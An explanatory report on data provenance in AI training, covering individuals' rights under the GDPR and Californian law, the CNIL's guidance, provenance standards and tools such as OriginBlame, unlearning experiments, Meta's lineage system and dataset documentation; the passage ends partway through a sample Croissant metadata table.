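# Data provenance and the duty to delete, exclude or seek consent for individuals' data in AI training

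## What developers owe individuals and what a provenance record is

Data provenance is the history of where a piece of data came from, when and on what terms someone collected it, and how it changed afterwards. In artificial intelligence, the term usually applies to training data, the text, images and code a developer uses to build a model. A provenance record is a stored account of that history. For one web page, it might contain the page's address, the date a crawler (a program that visits and copies pages) fetched it, the licence or opt-out notice that applied on that date, and the filters that later cut or rewrote the text.

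Developers collect much of their training data by automated crawling. The resulting datasets contain billions of items, many of them about people who have never dealt with the developer. Many of these people still have legal claims against it. They can ask where it got their data, object to the use, withdraw consent they once gave, or demand erasure. The developer then has to find the data, and how easily it can do so depends a good deal on what it recorded when it collected the data.

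### The duties in law

The European Union (2016) set out these duties most fully in its General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR. It covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person (the "data subject"). The duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. A company that scrapes the web to train its own model is a controller.

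Disclosure matters most, since a person who does not know that a developer holds her data is unlikely to use her other rights. Under Article 14, a controller that obtained the data from somewhere other than the data subject must tell her so unprompted, normally within a month, and must name the source. It is exempt if informing her is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect her interests in another way, such as a public notice. If she asks, Article 15 requires the controller to confirm whether it is processing her data, give her a copy, tell her who has received the data, and provide "any available information as to their source". How much it must disclose about the source depends largely on what counts as "available".

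Article 21 gives people a limited right to object to the processing of their data. It applies when the controller relies on a public task or on "legitimate interest", a legal ground for processing data without consent unless the person's own interests outweigh the controller's. Developers often rely on legitimate interest for training, so the right covers much scraped data. But the data subject must give grounds that relate to her particular situation, and the controller may continue processing if it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override hers. When she uses online services, she may object "by automated means using technical specifications", which is relevant to machine-readable opt-outs.

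Where a developer relies on consent instead, Article 7 requires it to be able to prove that the person agreed. The person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was. Withdrawal is not retroactive, however. If a developer trains a model in March and the person withdraws in June, the March training remains lawful, and any remaining dispute is about what the developer still holds and what it does next.

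Under Article 17 she can have her data erased if she withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains, if her objection succeeds, if the processing was unlawful, or if the controller no longer needs the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression and information, and research that erasure would seriously impair. Article 19 requires the controller to tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to tell her who those recipients are if she asks. If the controller published the data, it must also take reasonable steps under Article 17 to inform others who are processing them that she has asked for links and copies to be erased. Article 12 gives the controller one month to respond to any of these requests, or up to three in complex cases, and it normally can't charge for doing so.

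The nearest Californian rights come from the California Consumer Privacy Act. Residents can require a business to disclose, correct and delete their personal information, and the business has 45 days to respond, which can be extended by another 45, according to PPC Land's *California privacy law updates take effect January 1 2026*. The right to delete has covered only information that the business collected from the consumer herself, according to Sourcepoint's *California’s 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026). At the end of August 2026 the legislature passed SB 923, which extends the right to data that a business obtains from brokers and other third parties and requires certain online businesses to provide a web form or portal for requests, as MLex reported in *Calif. lawmakers pass bill expanding CCPA deletion rights* (2026). The state's privacy agency, which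 had sponsored the legislation, announced the result on 28 September in CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026), and the change takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is uncertain how much this helps people whose data a crawler picked up, because California's definition of personal information excludes much that is lawfully public.

California's Delete Act sets stricter rules for data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal details. It requires them to register annually and provides for a central deletion platform called DROP. A broker that cannot verify a deletion request must still treat it as an opt-out from the sale or sharing of the person's data within 45 days, according to Miller Nash's *California privacy key 2025 legislative changes*.

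European governments want to loosen the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new Article 88 bis would explicitly allow developers to process personal data to build and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. The European Commission's original proposal included an unconditional right to object, according to a working paper of the Council of the EU, the body in which the governments sit. The governments' version instead refers to Article 21, with all its conditions. The campaign group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that this reference adds nothing, since Article 21 applies anyway. KIberblick interprets it slightly more generously, as applying the right to AI processing on any legal ground. The governments also want to simplify the handling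 of "unfounded or excessive" requests, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the existing articles remain in force until it and the governments agree.

### From web page to model

A web page changes form several times before it is used to train a model. A crawler fetches the page and stores it in an archive with its address and the time of the visit. The best-known archives are those of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that lets anyone download them. Dataset builders then extract the text, remove spam and duplicates, and may strip out telephone numbers and email addresses before merging the rest with material from other sources. Next, software splits the text into tokens, words or fragments of words in numerical form, and packs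 them into long sequences. Training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, for each batch of sequences.

Each stage leaves a copy, often held by a different organisation. The archive keeps the page after the dataset builder has filtered it out, and other people may have used the builder's dataset to make their own datasets or models, which are called downstream copies. The finished model contains no list of the pages it was trained on, and regulators disagree on whether it contains personal data.

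A provenance record's usefulness to an individual depends on its granularity, meaning the size of the unit it describes. The coarsest record covers a whole dataset. For example, a developer might record that it used a particular Common Crawl archive, but nothing about the pages inside. A finer record lists source addresses, either domain names, which identify entire sites, or URLs, which identify single pages. The difference is large when the site is a newspaper with a hundred thousand articles. A still finer record gives each document or image in the dataset its own identifier, so that the developer can delete that item without deleting others. At the finest level, the developer records which range of tokens came from which document, and therefore at what point in training the model was trained on it.

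A developer can always work out the coarser records from the finer ones, but not the reverse. If it kept only the name of the archive, it has to search the archive again to learn whether a given page was there, and it still will not know whether the page passed the filters.

### One person and five items

Odile Ferrand, an invented physiotherapist in Lyon, appears online in five places. Her own website describes her practice. She posts on a cycling forum as "saltmarsh9" and once wrote there about her knee operation. A friend photographed her at a wedding and put the picture on a photo-sharing site with no surname in the caption. The regional newspaper named her in an article about residents who opposed a car park. A data broker copied the profile from her website onto its own and added an old home address.

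Odile is the data subject of all five. The other roles shift from item to item:

| Item | Author | Uploader | Site operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own site | Odile | Odile | Odile |
| Forum account | Odile | Odile | The forum's owner |
| Wedding photo | Her friend | Her friend | The photo-sharing company |
| News article | A journalist | The newspaper | The newspaper |
| Broker's profile | Odile in part, the broker in part | The broker | The broker |

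Much confusion about consent in AI training comes from conflating these roles. The GDPR rights belong to the data subject, regardless of who wrote or posted the item. Copyright normally begins with the author. The site operator decides whether the site carries an opt-out signal, a machine-readable statement that nobody should use its content for AI training. Odile can therefore place such a signal on only one of the five sites. If her friend licenses the wedding photo to a developer, the developer has the photographer's permission but not Odile's consent. The newspaper may block every crawler and so exclude an article that she would have been happy to see used in training.

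The uploader is also not always the author, and the broker's profile is the clearest example. She wrote most of the text, but she did not upload it, may never have seen the page, and cannot take it down herself.

### The French guidance and Article 11

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, has twice set out officially and in detail which records a developer must keep. Its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), a draft for consultation, required developers who scraped the web to retain "the domain names, but also the URLs" of the pages, so that they could pass them on to anyone who asked. A developer that combined several datasets had to be able to trace each person's data to its source, and could provide a list of all its sources instead only if this proved impossible.

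The CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) summarises the consultation's 62 responses, 28 of them from private companies. Many respondents opposed the demand for precise information on sources, arguing that Article 14 does not explicitly require it, that lists of sources would expose trade secrets, and that they might make it easier to extract training data from a model. Others answered that people generally never learn that a developer has used their data, and that they need URLs and domain names to find out. Respondents also disagreed about whether developers should keep URLs. The GDPR does not oblige anyone to keep identifiers in order to answer requests, and a stored URL makes it easier to identify people again.

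The CNIL relented, and its current text, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), no longer obliges developers to keep every URL. It had announced its final recommendations on 7 February 2025 in *AI and GDPR* (2025). Telling the public which domains and pages a developer scraped is now only good practice.

Article 11 of the GDPR is behind the change. If a controller's purposes do not require it to identify anyone, it need not "maintain, acquire or process additional information" solely to comply with the regulation. If it can also demonstrate that it is unable to identify a person who writes to it, it must tell her so where possible, and Articles 15 to 20, which include access, erasure and the notice to recipients, do not apply unless she provides further information that identifies her. That list omits the right to object in Article 21, but Article 12 allows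 a controller that has demonstrated its inability to refuse an objection as well. IAPP's *Article 11 GDPR processing data that does not require identification* describes the article as an expression of data minimisation, the principle that a controller should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires. On this view, nobody should be able to use individuals' rights as an excuse to collect more data about them.

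The CNIL applies the article generously to training data, because a developer does not, in principle, need to know who appears in its dataset. A company that has blurred the faces in a set of photographs to satisfy minimisation does not have to keep the unblurred versions in case someone makes a request. A developer also does not have to keep identifying data just so people can withdraw consent later, if it told them about this limit before they consented. If it cannot identify the people in the training data, it does not have to keep the data for future requests.

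The CNIL still insists that developers keep "sufficient documentation" of their sources to be consistent with Article 15 and to prove their own compliance, though how much is sufficient depends on the case. A company that reuses a medical dataset to train an image-analysis system has to record where the dataset came from and, where possible, how to contact the original controller. For a scraped text collection too large to search by keyword, the CNIL suggests an index of URLs like that of Common Crawl, so that the developer can look up the address of a page the person supplies, but it leaves the choice of method to the developer. If Odile is present and identifiable in the dataset, she is entitled to everything in Article 15, but the developer only has to give her the source information it has. If it has nothing more exact, it must give her a list of all the sources it used.

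The rules on public notices vary in the same way. According to the CNIL's consultation summary, a developer with a few sources generally has to name them precisely, while one with very many can usually list categories and perhaps name some typical sites. A large volume of data does not by itself excuse a developer from informing people individually. Where individual notice is required, the CNIL's *Informing data subjects* allows at most a month after the organisation retrieves the data. The regulator also recommends waiting a reasonable time between informing people and training on their data, because their rights are harder to exercise once a model exists.

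Several of the CNIL's other recommendations depend on records of some kind. It encourages ways to object before collection, such as a list of people whose data the crawler should not collect. It suggests that those who share datasets log downloads or provide access through a controlled interface, so that they know whom to notify of a deletion. It also suggests that their licences require re-users to apply deletions. It asks developers to tell each requester whether they interpreted the request as concerning the dataset or the model, and to publish updates so that people can see how far their requests were carried out. For a model that holds personal data, it prefers retraining, or output filters where retraining would be disproportionate.

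Keeping source records is reasonably compatible with Article 11 in law. The article is an exemption, not a ban, so a developer that keeps URLs to remove duplicates or respect opt-outs does not breach it. A URL also points to a page, which may contain nothing about anyone. In practice, the distinction between source records and personal data is less clear. The address of Odile's forum profile may well contain "saltmarsh9", and the address of the broker's page may contain her full name. The provenance record would then be personal data itself, subject to the same principle of minimisation.

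The final guidance also gives developers an incentive to record less, because Article 15 covers only "available" information. The burden of proof limits this incentive. The developer must show that it cannot identify the person and must keep enough documentation to satisfy a regulator, though how much is enough remains a matter of judgement. Odile could have expected to learn the exact pages under the draft rule. Under the final one, she may receive a list of archives and must then find and supply the addresses herself. She can easily do this for her own site, but the list is almost useless for finding the broker's profile, which she has never seen.

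### Can a developer anonymise data and still answer requests?

A more radical objection comes from Lokke Moerel, a professor of ICT law at Tilburg University and, as White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, written partly in answer to the CNIL's earlier proposals, Moerel argued that European regulators make two incompatible demands. They let developers rely on legitimate interest for scraping only with safeguards, which include anonymising or pseudonymising personal data immediately after collection, but they also insist that people keep their rights over the training data. If a developer has removed the personal data as thoroughly as it can, there is little left for those rights to apply to. If it keeps traceable records so that it can respond to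 requests, the records help it to identify people again, and the data is no longer anonymous.

According to Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France*, the CNIL suggests replacing identifiers with random pseudonyms that differ for each piece of content, so that nobody can link a person's items. A developer that follows this advice will replace Odile's username, "saltmarsh9", with a different string in every post. When she later supplies her username, as the CNIL says she may, a search of the dataset will find nothing.

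Moerel also raises practical objections. Matching a submitted document against the training data will mostly fail for text, because extraction and filtering have changed its form, so a negative answer proves little. The prospects are better for images. A rejection list would amount to an opt-out database for the whole population, and people who never heard of it would be worse off. Deleting an item from the dataset does not change existing models. Moerel concludes that the law should protect private individuals by anonymising the training data and blocking personal data in model outputs, and that rights over the training data mislead people about what they will get.

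The argument is strong against the view that a right to delete training data will, on its own, change what a model says, but it is weaker against the right itself. Moerel concedes that a developer cannot delete all personal data and still train a working language model, since the model has to learn how sentences refer to people. Developers can filter out card numbers and email addresses by their format, but names and the facts around them are much harder to remove without destroying the context. Some personal data will therefore remain in the dataset, and the rights can still apply to it. A scraped page also doesn't become anonymous when the developer discards its URL. If the dataset contains the newspaper's sentence about Odile and the car park word for word, anyone can paste it into a search engine and find the article. The conflict Moerel describes is real where a developer has thoroughly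 transformed its data, but much less so where it has copied text from the web and merely lost track of the source.

According to KIberblick, the governments' proposals would add a new Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal data when held by a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. A developer that bought such a dataset might then owe those people nothing, as long as it could not identify them.

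Developers may therefore not always need provenance records to fulfil these duties. Odile's name appears in the text of the news article, so a developer could find the article by searching for her name, without a record of where the page came from. The same search would not find the wedding photo.

A provenance record alone may not be enough for a developer to fulfil a person's request. A flawless record of the photo would include its address, the date of the crawl and the site's terms, but not the fact that the woman on the left is Odile. Even when the developer knows which item is hers, it may have a lawful reason to refuse her request, or no good way to act on it in a model it has already trained.

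The remaining question is whether anyone can keep such records for billions of pages, in fine enough detail, through every stage at which software cuts, merges and reshuffles the text. That depends first on what a crawler records when it fetches a page and how much of that information is kept in the dataset.

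## Recording sources at collection and keeping them through processing

Some facts about a web page are available only at the moment of the crawl. The owner may change the licence a week later, add an opt-out signal or take the page down, and a developer that noted nothing at the time cannot recover the earlier state by visiting again. It can work out other facts, such as the page's language or length, from its own copy whenever it likes. The fields worth storing at collection are mostly the perishable ones:

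| Field | What a developer can do with it | Duty it serves |
|---|---|---|
| URL | Name the source, and find the item when someone supplies an address | Disclosure of sources (Articles 14 and 15), erasure (Article 17) |
| Time of the visit | Match the copy to the terms and consents in force that day | Proof of consent and handling of withdrawal (Article 7) |
| Content hash | Recognise the same content at another address or in someone else's dataset | Erasure, notice to recipients (Article 19) |
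| Licence | Show what the author permitted | Mainly duties to authors under copyright |
| Opt-out state | Show which signal applied at the time | Exclusion, objection by automated means (Article 21) |

A content hash is a short string that software computes from the exact bytes of a file. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Hashes can therefore find exact copies of a file but not near-copies.

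The opt-out field needs at least three values: signal found, no signal found, and not checked. If a developer leaves the field blank both when the site had no signal and when the crawler never looked for one, it cannot later prove which happened. Giving each item its own identifier also helps, because later stages then have to carry only that identifier and the other fields can stay in a separate table. Much of this is voluntary in Europe, now that the CNIL has dropped its proposal that developers keep every URL.

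### Standards for datasets, tables and columns

The most general provenance standard is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-DM* offers a model for recording the people, institutions, entities and activities behind a piece of data, and *PROV-N* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines a notation for such records. For Odile's practice website, a developer might record that a crawl on 3 March (an activity) generated an archived copy (an entity), that Common Crawl (an agent) ran the crawl, and that a text file in the dataset derives from the copy.

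PROV does not set a level of detail, so an entity can be an archive, a page or a single sentence. Two developers could both use PROV and still be unable to read each other's records. CDIF, a framework for exchanging data between fields of research, reports that in PROV and almost all the other standards it considered, descriptions of a process mean little outside one field until somebody specialises the model.

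Industry has chosen fixed metadata fields instead. The Data & Trust Alliance's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023), from a group of large companies, proposed eight kinds of metadata, including source, legal rights, generation date and lineage (what has happened to the data since), and one provenance identifier for each dataset. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists baseline fields including a title, an issuer, a creation date, a storage location, a privacy level and a licence.

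A company needs these fields when it buys data. IBM tested whether the standards would speed up its data clearance, the internal review that decides whether staff may use a dataset. OASIS's *Call for Participation* cites a 58% reduction in processing time for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own. These figures don't show whether the standards would help Odile find out if she is in a dataset.

OASIS, an open technical standards body, took over the Alliance's work in 2025. Its committee planned to tag data down to the level of databases, tables and columns, and to publish final standards by the end of that year, but the first draft is dated 7 May 2026. According to Kelly (2026), in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, the ballot on the draft needed five yes votes and received six. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version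 1.0 CSD01* (2026) gave the public until 12 June to respond.

Engineers also use version-control and lineage tools, which track data automatically. DVC, for instance, records which version of a file went into a training run. Slack built its own lineage service, partly to trace individual columns. Xue (2026), in *OriginBlame*, compared nine existing tools with a new one and found that none of the nine lets a developer withdraw a particular author's records.

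| Standard or tool | Unit it describes | Withdrawal by author? |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Whatever the user chooses | Only if the user builds it |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Dataset | No |
| OASIS committee's planned tags | Database, table, column | No |
| DVC | File or dataset | No |
| LakeFS | Dataset or table | No |
| Delta Lake | Table | No |
| MLflow, Weights & Biases | Experiment | No |
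| yProv4ML | Dataset | No |
| DLProv | Task | No |
| Dolt | Row, with its last modifier only | No |
| WikiWho | Token | No |
| OriginBlame | Record or range of tokens | Yes |

Column tags are informative in a customer database, where one column holds birth dates and another postcodes. In a web-scale dataset, a single column holds all the text, so any tag on it applies equally to Odile's forum post about her knee and to billions of other documents. Her data occupies a few rows, so a developer needs a record for each row to act on an individual's request.

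### Where the link breaks

Suppose the crawler stored Odile's practice page with all the fields above. Extraction software then takes the main text from the page and discards menus, adverts and footers. It may discard the licence too, since websites often put it in the footer. The extracted text also has a different hash from the page. The software can still keep the link between them just by copying the item's identifier across, because each page produces one text.

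Sources are harder to keep track of through deduplication. The broker's profile repeats most of what Odile wrote on her own site, so the software may treat the two pages as near-duplicates and drop one along with its URL. If it keeps the broker's copy and Odile asks about her site's address, the developer can truthfully reply that the dataset has nothing from there, even though her words remain in it under the broker's address. An opt-out signal on her site would not have kept them out either. Dataset builders can store the addresses of all discarded copies with the copy they keep, although the list for a standard cookie notice might run to millions.

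Developers may also have a language model rewrite pages, for instance as questions and answers, and train on the result. The rewritten text will not match the page's hash and may not share a complete sentence with it. The software can still attach the page's identifier to each text the model produces from it, but the identifier will not show the source of any detail about Odile that the model adds from its own training. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, warn that training on model-written text adds a second layer of unknown sources and may pass on proprietary data that the earlier model's developer collected by accident.

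Tokenization and packing remove any remaining record of who wrote each document. For example, if three documents produce 300, 500 and 200 tokens, packing software might join them end to end and cut the stream into sequences of 400. The second document then begins in the first sequence and fills all of the next, and its token IDs do not record its author. Xue checked the standard output of Datatrove, a toolkit for preparing large text datasets, and found document boundaries but no author information. Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, also discards author information.

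A developer can easily track which tokens came from which document if it saves each document's identifier and token count, in order, before the boundaries between documents are lost. For example, if three documents have 300, 500 and 200 tokens, the second occupies tokens 301 to 800. If the software shuffles the sequences before training, the developer also has to save the new order.

There is no comparable repair for training, the last step. Hohensinner and colleagues explain that a developer that lost the link earlier cannot recover it from the model's parameters.

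### How OriginBlame keeps the link

OriginBlame, which Xue released in July 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to carry a source through all of these stages. A developer adds one function call to its existing software at the point where it writes each training record to disk. The tool then stores the provenance in plain text files, in three linked layers:

- The authors layer has an entry for each person, with a name, an email address and a flag showing whether that person has withdrawn.
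- The sections layer has an entry for each source, such as a wiki page, with its authors, licence and year.
- The document index has an entry for each training record, with a hash of the record and a list of the sections that it came from.

A separate token index stores the token counts described above and links each one to the same sections and authors.

When an author withdraws, the developer sets the flag only on that author's entry. A query then follows the links from the author to the sections and then to the records, and returns every matching line. The developer can delete these lines with another command, which works only after a withdrawal. For tokens, the tool produces a list of ones and zeros that marks the documents to forget, and unlearning software can use this list directly. The tool never deletes entries from the token index, because removing one would shift the position of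 every later entry.

Some of these design choices are useful to engineers but can make legal duties harder to meet. Another command restores deleted lines from an archive, so a developer with a duty to erase would have to clear the archive too. The authors layer is a searchable list of who contributed what, and Xue acknowledges that someone could misuse it to target individuals. He suggests replacing names and emails with the author's hashed identifier and keeping an encrypted key elsewhere. But the tool computes that identifier from the name and email address, so anyone who knows both can compute it again and look the person up.

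OriginBlame passes on authorship that the source already records, as Wikipedia does in its page histories. It cannot discover who wrote an unsigned page and does not try to guess. Developers also cannot add OriginBlame to a dataset they have already built.

### Tests on Wikipedia and Linux

Xue tested the tool on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors. The main measure was over-deletion, the ratio of data deleted to data that had to be deleted. Xue took a sample of 10,000 records. If one of four contributors withdrew and the developer knew only that the contributor was somewhere in the dataset, the developer would have to discard all 10,000 records.

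| Contributor | Records to delete | Over-deletion without record-level tracking |
|---|---|---|
| InternetArchiveBot | 7,953 | 1.3 times |
| A second contributor | 1,712 | 5.8 times |
| A third | 499 | 20 times |
| A fourth | 99 | 101 times |

The last figure is simply 10,000 divided by 99. The developer would destroy 9,901 records that nobody had asked it to delete. (The paper's abstract gives the impression that OriginBlame reduces over-deletion from 101 times to 1.3, but both figures describe deletion of the whole dataset, for different contributors.)

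The over-deletion ratio is the inverse of the contributor's share of the dataset, so it depends more on the dataset's size than on the tool. If the same 99 records had been in a dataset of ten million, the ratio would have been about 101,000. It would be larger still for one person in a web-scale dataset, and no developer would delete that much data to comply. This is a strong reason to keep a more detailed record of sources.

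It is a weaker argument for OriginBlame in particular. Each record in this test came from exactly one wiki page, and Xue notes that deleting by page would have given the same result as deleting by record, so a list of page addresses for each contributor would have worked as well. Deleting a record is also out of proportion to many of these contributions. All the records of the four contributors came from pages with several authors. InternetArchiveBot mostly repairs dead links, and withdrawing its work would delete four fifths of the sample, nearly all of it text by other people.

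Xue also tested what happens when someone edits the data after OriginBlame has recorded it. Software altered 10% of the lines, deleted 5% and inserted another 5%. Matching by hash recovered about 85% of the links. A second pass compared embeddings, numerical representations in which texts of similar meaning lie close together, and raised recovery to between 96% and 98%. However, the inserted lines were copies of existing ones with 15% of their letters changed. The test contained no unrelated text, so it did not measure how often the second pass would credit such text to the wrong author. Real cleaning could also break many more hash matches, because OriginBlame does not standardise text before hashing it. A routine step that removes double spaces would break the match for every document that contains one.

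Tracking provenance added moderate overhead. It slowed processing by 1.3% to 4.0% in HuggingFace Datasets, a popular library for handling training data, and by 2.1% to 19.0% in Datatrove, where the slowdown showed no steady trend as the dataset grew. The provenance files added 33% to storage at 1,000 pages and 23% at the full size. Finding all of one author's tokens took at most 69 milliseconds.

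The full set comes to 712 million tokens. FineWeb, a public dataset of filtered web text, has up to 15 trillion according to Hohensinner and colleagues, about 21,000 times as many. At two bytes per token, FineWeb would fill 30 terabytes. If the provenance files still added 23%, they would need about 7 more, a trivial expense for a company that trains large models. An author search through 220,000 records took 80 milliseconds, so a search through ten billion might take about an hour if the time grew in proportion, well within the month the GDPR allows. These are extrapolations, and some of the tool's methods may not work at that scale. For example, it merges the files from parallel workers one after another and blocks searches until it has finished.

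Tracking slowed Datatrove more in a test on the source code of the Linux operating system. Speed fell by 26% at 1,000 files and 41% at 10,000, because source files are small and tracking takes up more of the total time. Storage grew by no more than 6%. Deleting whole files to remove the contributions of Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, would have removed nine times too many lines in the smallest sample and 1.3 times too many in the full set of about 44,000 files. Part of this improvement is probably an artefact, because Xue traced authorship line by line for only 1,000 files and used a coarser method for the rest, which makes deletion by file look more accurate than it is.

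Linux also shows that a tool relying on authorship recorded elsewhere can inherit errors in that record. The project's current version history begins in April 2005, when Torvalds imported the existing code in a single step. A line-by-line trace therefore credits him with old lines that other people wrote. OriginBlame would repeat the mistake, and those people would get no results if they searched for their own work.

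Most web pages have no version history, and Xue leaves support for Common Crawl archives to future work. Even a perfect list of authors would omit many people with rights under the GDPR, which gives those rights to the data subject, the person the data is about. For example, the subject of a Wikipedia biography is not listed among its contributors unless she has edited it, which Wikipedia discourages.

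### Does a precise forget set help unlearning?

If a model has already trained on the records, a developer can try machine unlearning, which changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never used them. Unlearning requires a forget set, the exact records whose influence the developer wants to remove, and researchers usually assume they have one. Xue tested whether a forget set drawn from provenance records works better than a random set of the same size.

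He used a language model to turn 10,000 wiki pages into questions and answers, and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on them. He then picked three contributors and built three forget sets for each: the records that OriginBlame attributed to the contributor, all records from pages the contributor had worked on with others, and random records. He applied two unlearning methods to each set, for a total of 18 runs.

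One method, RMU, steers the model's internal activity away from the material to be forgotten. It produced little forgetting with any of the sets at the settings Xue chose. The other, NPO, trains the model to treat the forget-set answers as undesirable, and had clearer effects. The table gives the damage to the rest of the model as perplexity on the retained text, which measures how badly the model predicts that text (lower is better). It also gives the share of forget-set answers that the model could still complete from a partial prompt. Before unlearning, perplexity was 5.0 and the model could complete 76% of the answers.

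| Contributor's share of training tokens | Perplexity on retained text: record, page, random | Answers still recoverable: record, page, random |
|---|---|---|
| 35.9% | 7.0, 7.5, 7.5 | 50%, 64%, 5% |
| 11.3% | 6.3, 5.9, 7.5 | 88%, 92%, 45% |
| 5.4% | 6.5, 5.5, 7.4 | 79%, 96%, 15% |

Record-level sets did 7% to 16% less damage than random sets, and page-level sets did even less for two of the three contributors. Provenance therefore reduced damage on this measure, but the finest granularity was not always the best. Provenance made no consistent difference on another measure of damage, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

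More troublingly, after unlearning with the record-level sets, the model could still complete between half and nearly nine tenths of the answers it was supposed to forget, far more than with the random sets. Xue's explanation is that the model's knowledge extended beyond individual records. This is plausible for Wikipedia, where many pages repeat the same facts, but he accepts that the unlearning may simply have been too weak. In that case, the lighter damage may be partly because the model forgot less.

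Xue also cites as evidence a membership inference test, which uses the model's behaviour to predict whether an item was in its training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The NPO runs scored 0.61 to 0.83 with provenance sets and 0.47 to 0.58 with random ones, which Xue regards as a sign that the provenance sets contained material the model had memorised. But the model scored 0.51 before any unlearning, so the higher scores could equally be an effect of the unlearning itself.

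Each result comes from a single run on one small model and one source of text, and the retained text differed between conditions. Wikipedia may also be an unusually hard case, because its contributors edit unrelated topics. A model might more easily forget a person with a single website about her own practice, but nobody has tried this with OriginBlame. Xue concludes that locating the source is necessary but not sufficient for unlearning.

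### Data that comes with an account

Chat logs, posts and messages are much easier to trace to a person than scraped pages. They reach the company with a user identifier attached, because the service needs one to show Odile her own conversations. A simple database query should find her data, but it is harder to know where all the copies went.

In 2021 privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote a memo, later obtained by Motherboard, that compared the company's user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked how anyone could put the ink back in the bottle. "We can’t confidently make controlled policy changes or external commitments", they wrote, such as a promise not to use certain data for a certain purpose. Facebook replied that the memo left out its extensive processes and controls, and that it was wrong to infer that the company had broken the law. Its representatives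 conceded that it did not have technical control over every piece of data, but said that an opt-out flag already followed data that users had excluded from advertising. A former employee suggested that the disorder helped Facebook, because a company of that size can plausibly claim not to know what data it has.

The memo was about advertising, and Facebook already had a framework for deletion called DELF. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) explains that developers annotate their data with deletion rules instead of writing deletion code by hand, and reports that the framework helped them correct thousands of omissions and dozens of mistakes. This suggests that DELF is useful, but also that deletion may be less reliable at companies that have user identifiers but no such checks.

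Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since built a lineage system that maps how data moves between its systems. Meta (2024) found that combining lineage with access checks still meant auditing a great many tables and other assets one by one, so it added Policy Zones, which control how running software may process and transfer data. Before it could trace anything, Meta (2025) spent several years listing, structuring and labelling millions of data assets.

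The company uses the religious views that people enter on Facebook Dating as an example of how it traces data. Software samples the values that enter and leave a web system and compares them. If "Buddhist" goes in and "Buddhist" comes out, even inside a longer string, the software records a flow with high confidence. If a list of two religions goes in and the number 2 comes out, the software finds no match, and a person may have to review the case. In the data warehouse, the software analyses the database queries that copy one table to another. For AI models, it reads the configuration of each training job, which names the input tables and the resulting model.

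Labelling remains difficult at this scale. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which might hold a person's age or the time left before a temporary file expires. Fixed rules settle about 85% of such cases. A language model handles the rest, using roughly 400 times as much computation.

The map is now large enough for Meta to use it to control training directly. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes how the company handles data from its AI glasses. A training job that uses protected data starts only if every input is permitted for that purpose. *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis* (Jha and Aydin, 2026) reports that the map had billions of connections by June 2026. All of this is Meta's own account, and the company has published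 no figure for how much of its data the system covers.

The lineage system describes tables, columns and models, not individual people. Meta can use it to find out which models trained on the table of religious views, but not whether Odile's answer was in the table at the time. For that, Meta also needs the user identifier in each row and a copy of the table as it stood on the day of training. With all of these, a company can in principle trace a person's data to a model. A developer that scraped the same information from the web has no user identifier.

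Companies can also give up this advantage, sometimes for good reasons. In its notice on training data, Meta says it may de-identify certain data as part of its processing to protect people's privacy. Once a company has removed the user identifiers from its chat logs without keeping a key, it can no longer find Odile's conversations by her account, and may be able to rely on Article 11 when she asks for them. Identifiers also don't help a company find data about people who are only mentioned in a chat. If Odile's friend asks a chatbot for advice about Odile's knee, the log is filed under the friend's account.

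## Dataset documentation and how accurate it is

Companies rarely share their crawl logs and lineage systems, so outsiders depend on published documentation, which nearly always describes a dataset as a whole. The best-known format is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues published in 2021. Dataset builders answer questions in prose about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, which uses they recommend, and how they will distribute and maintain it. A year later, researchers at Google proposed data cards, which summarise much the same facts in a more structured form. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI datasets and models, has a similar "dataset card" for each dataset, with a header for details such as the licence.

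Prose of this kind is expensive to write and hard to standardise, as Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, point out. Croissant, a metadata format that appeared in 2024, uses fixed fields that software can read. Arda and colleagues count 30 in the current version. Ten cover basic facts such as the name and licence, and 20 "Responsible AI" fields cover matters such as collection, processing and limitations. A shortened entry for an invented dataset might look like this:

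| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| name | French Local Web |
| description | Text of 40 million pages from small businesses, forums and regional news sites |
| creator | A university laboratory |
| license | CC BY 4.0 |
| inLanguage | French |
| rai:dataCollection | Extracted from a Common Crawl archive |
| rai:dataCollectionTimeframe | January to March 2026 |
| rai:dataPreprocessingProtocol | Removed duplicates, masked email addresses and telephone numbers |
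| rai:dataLimitations | May contain names and health information |

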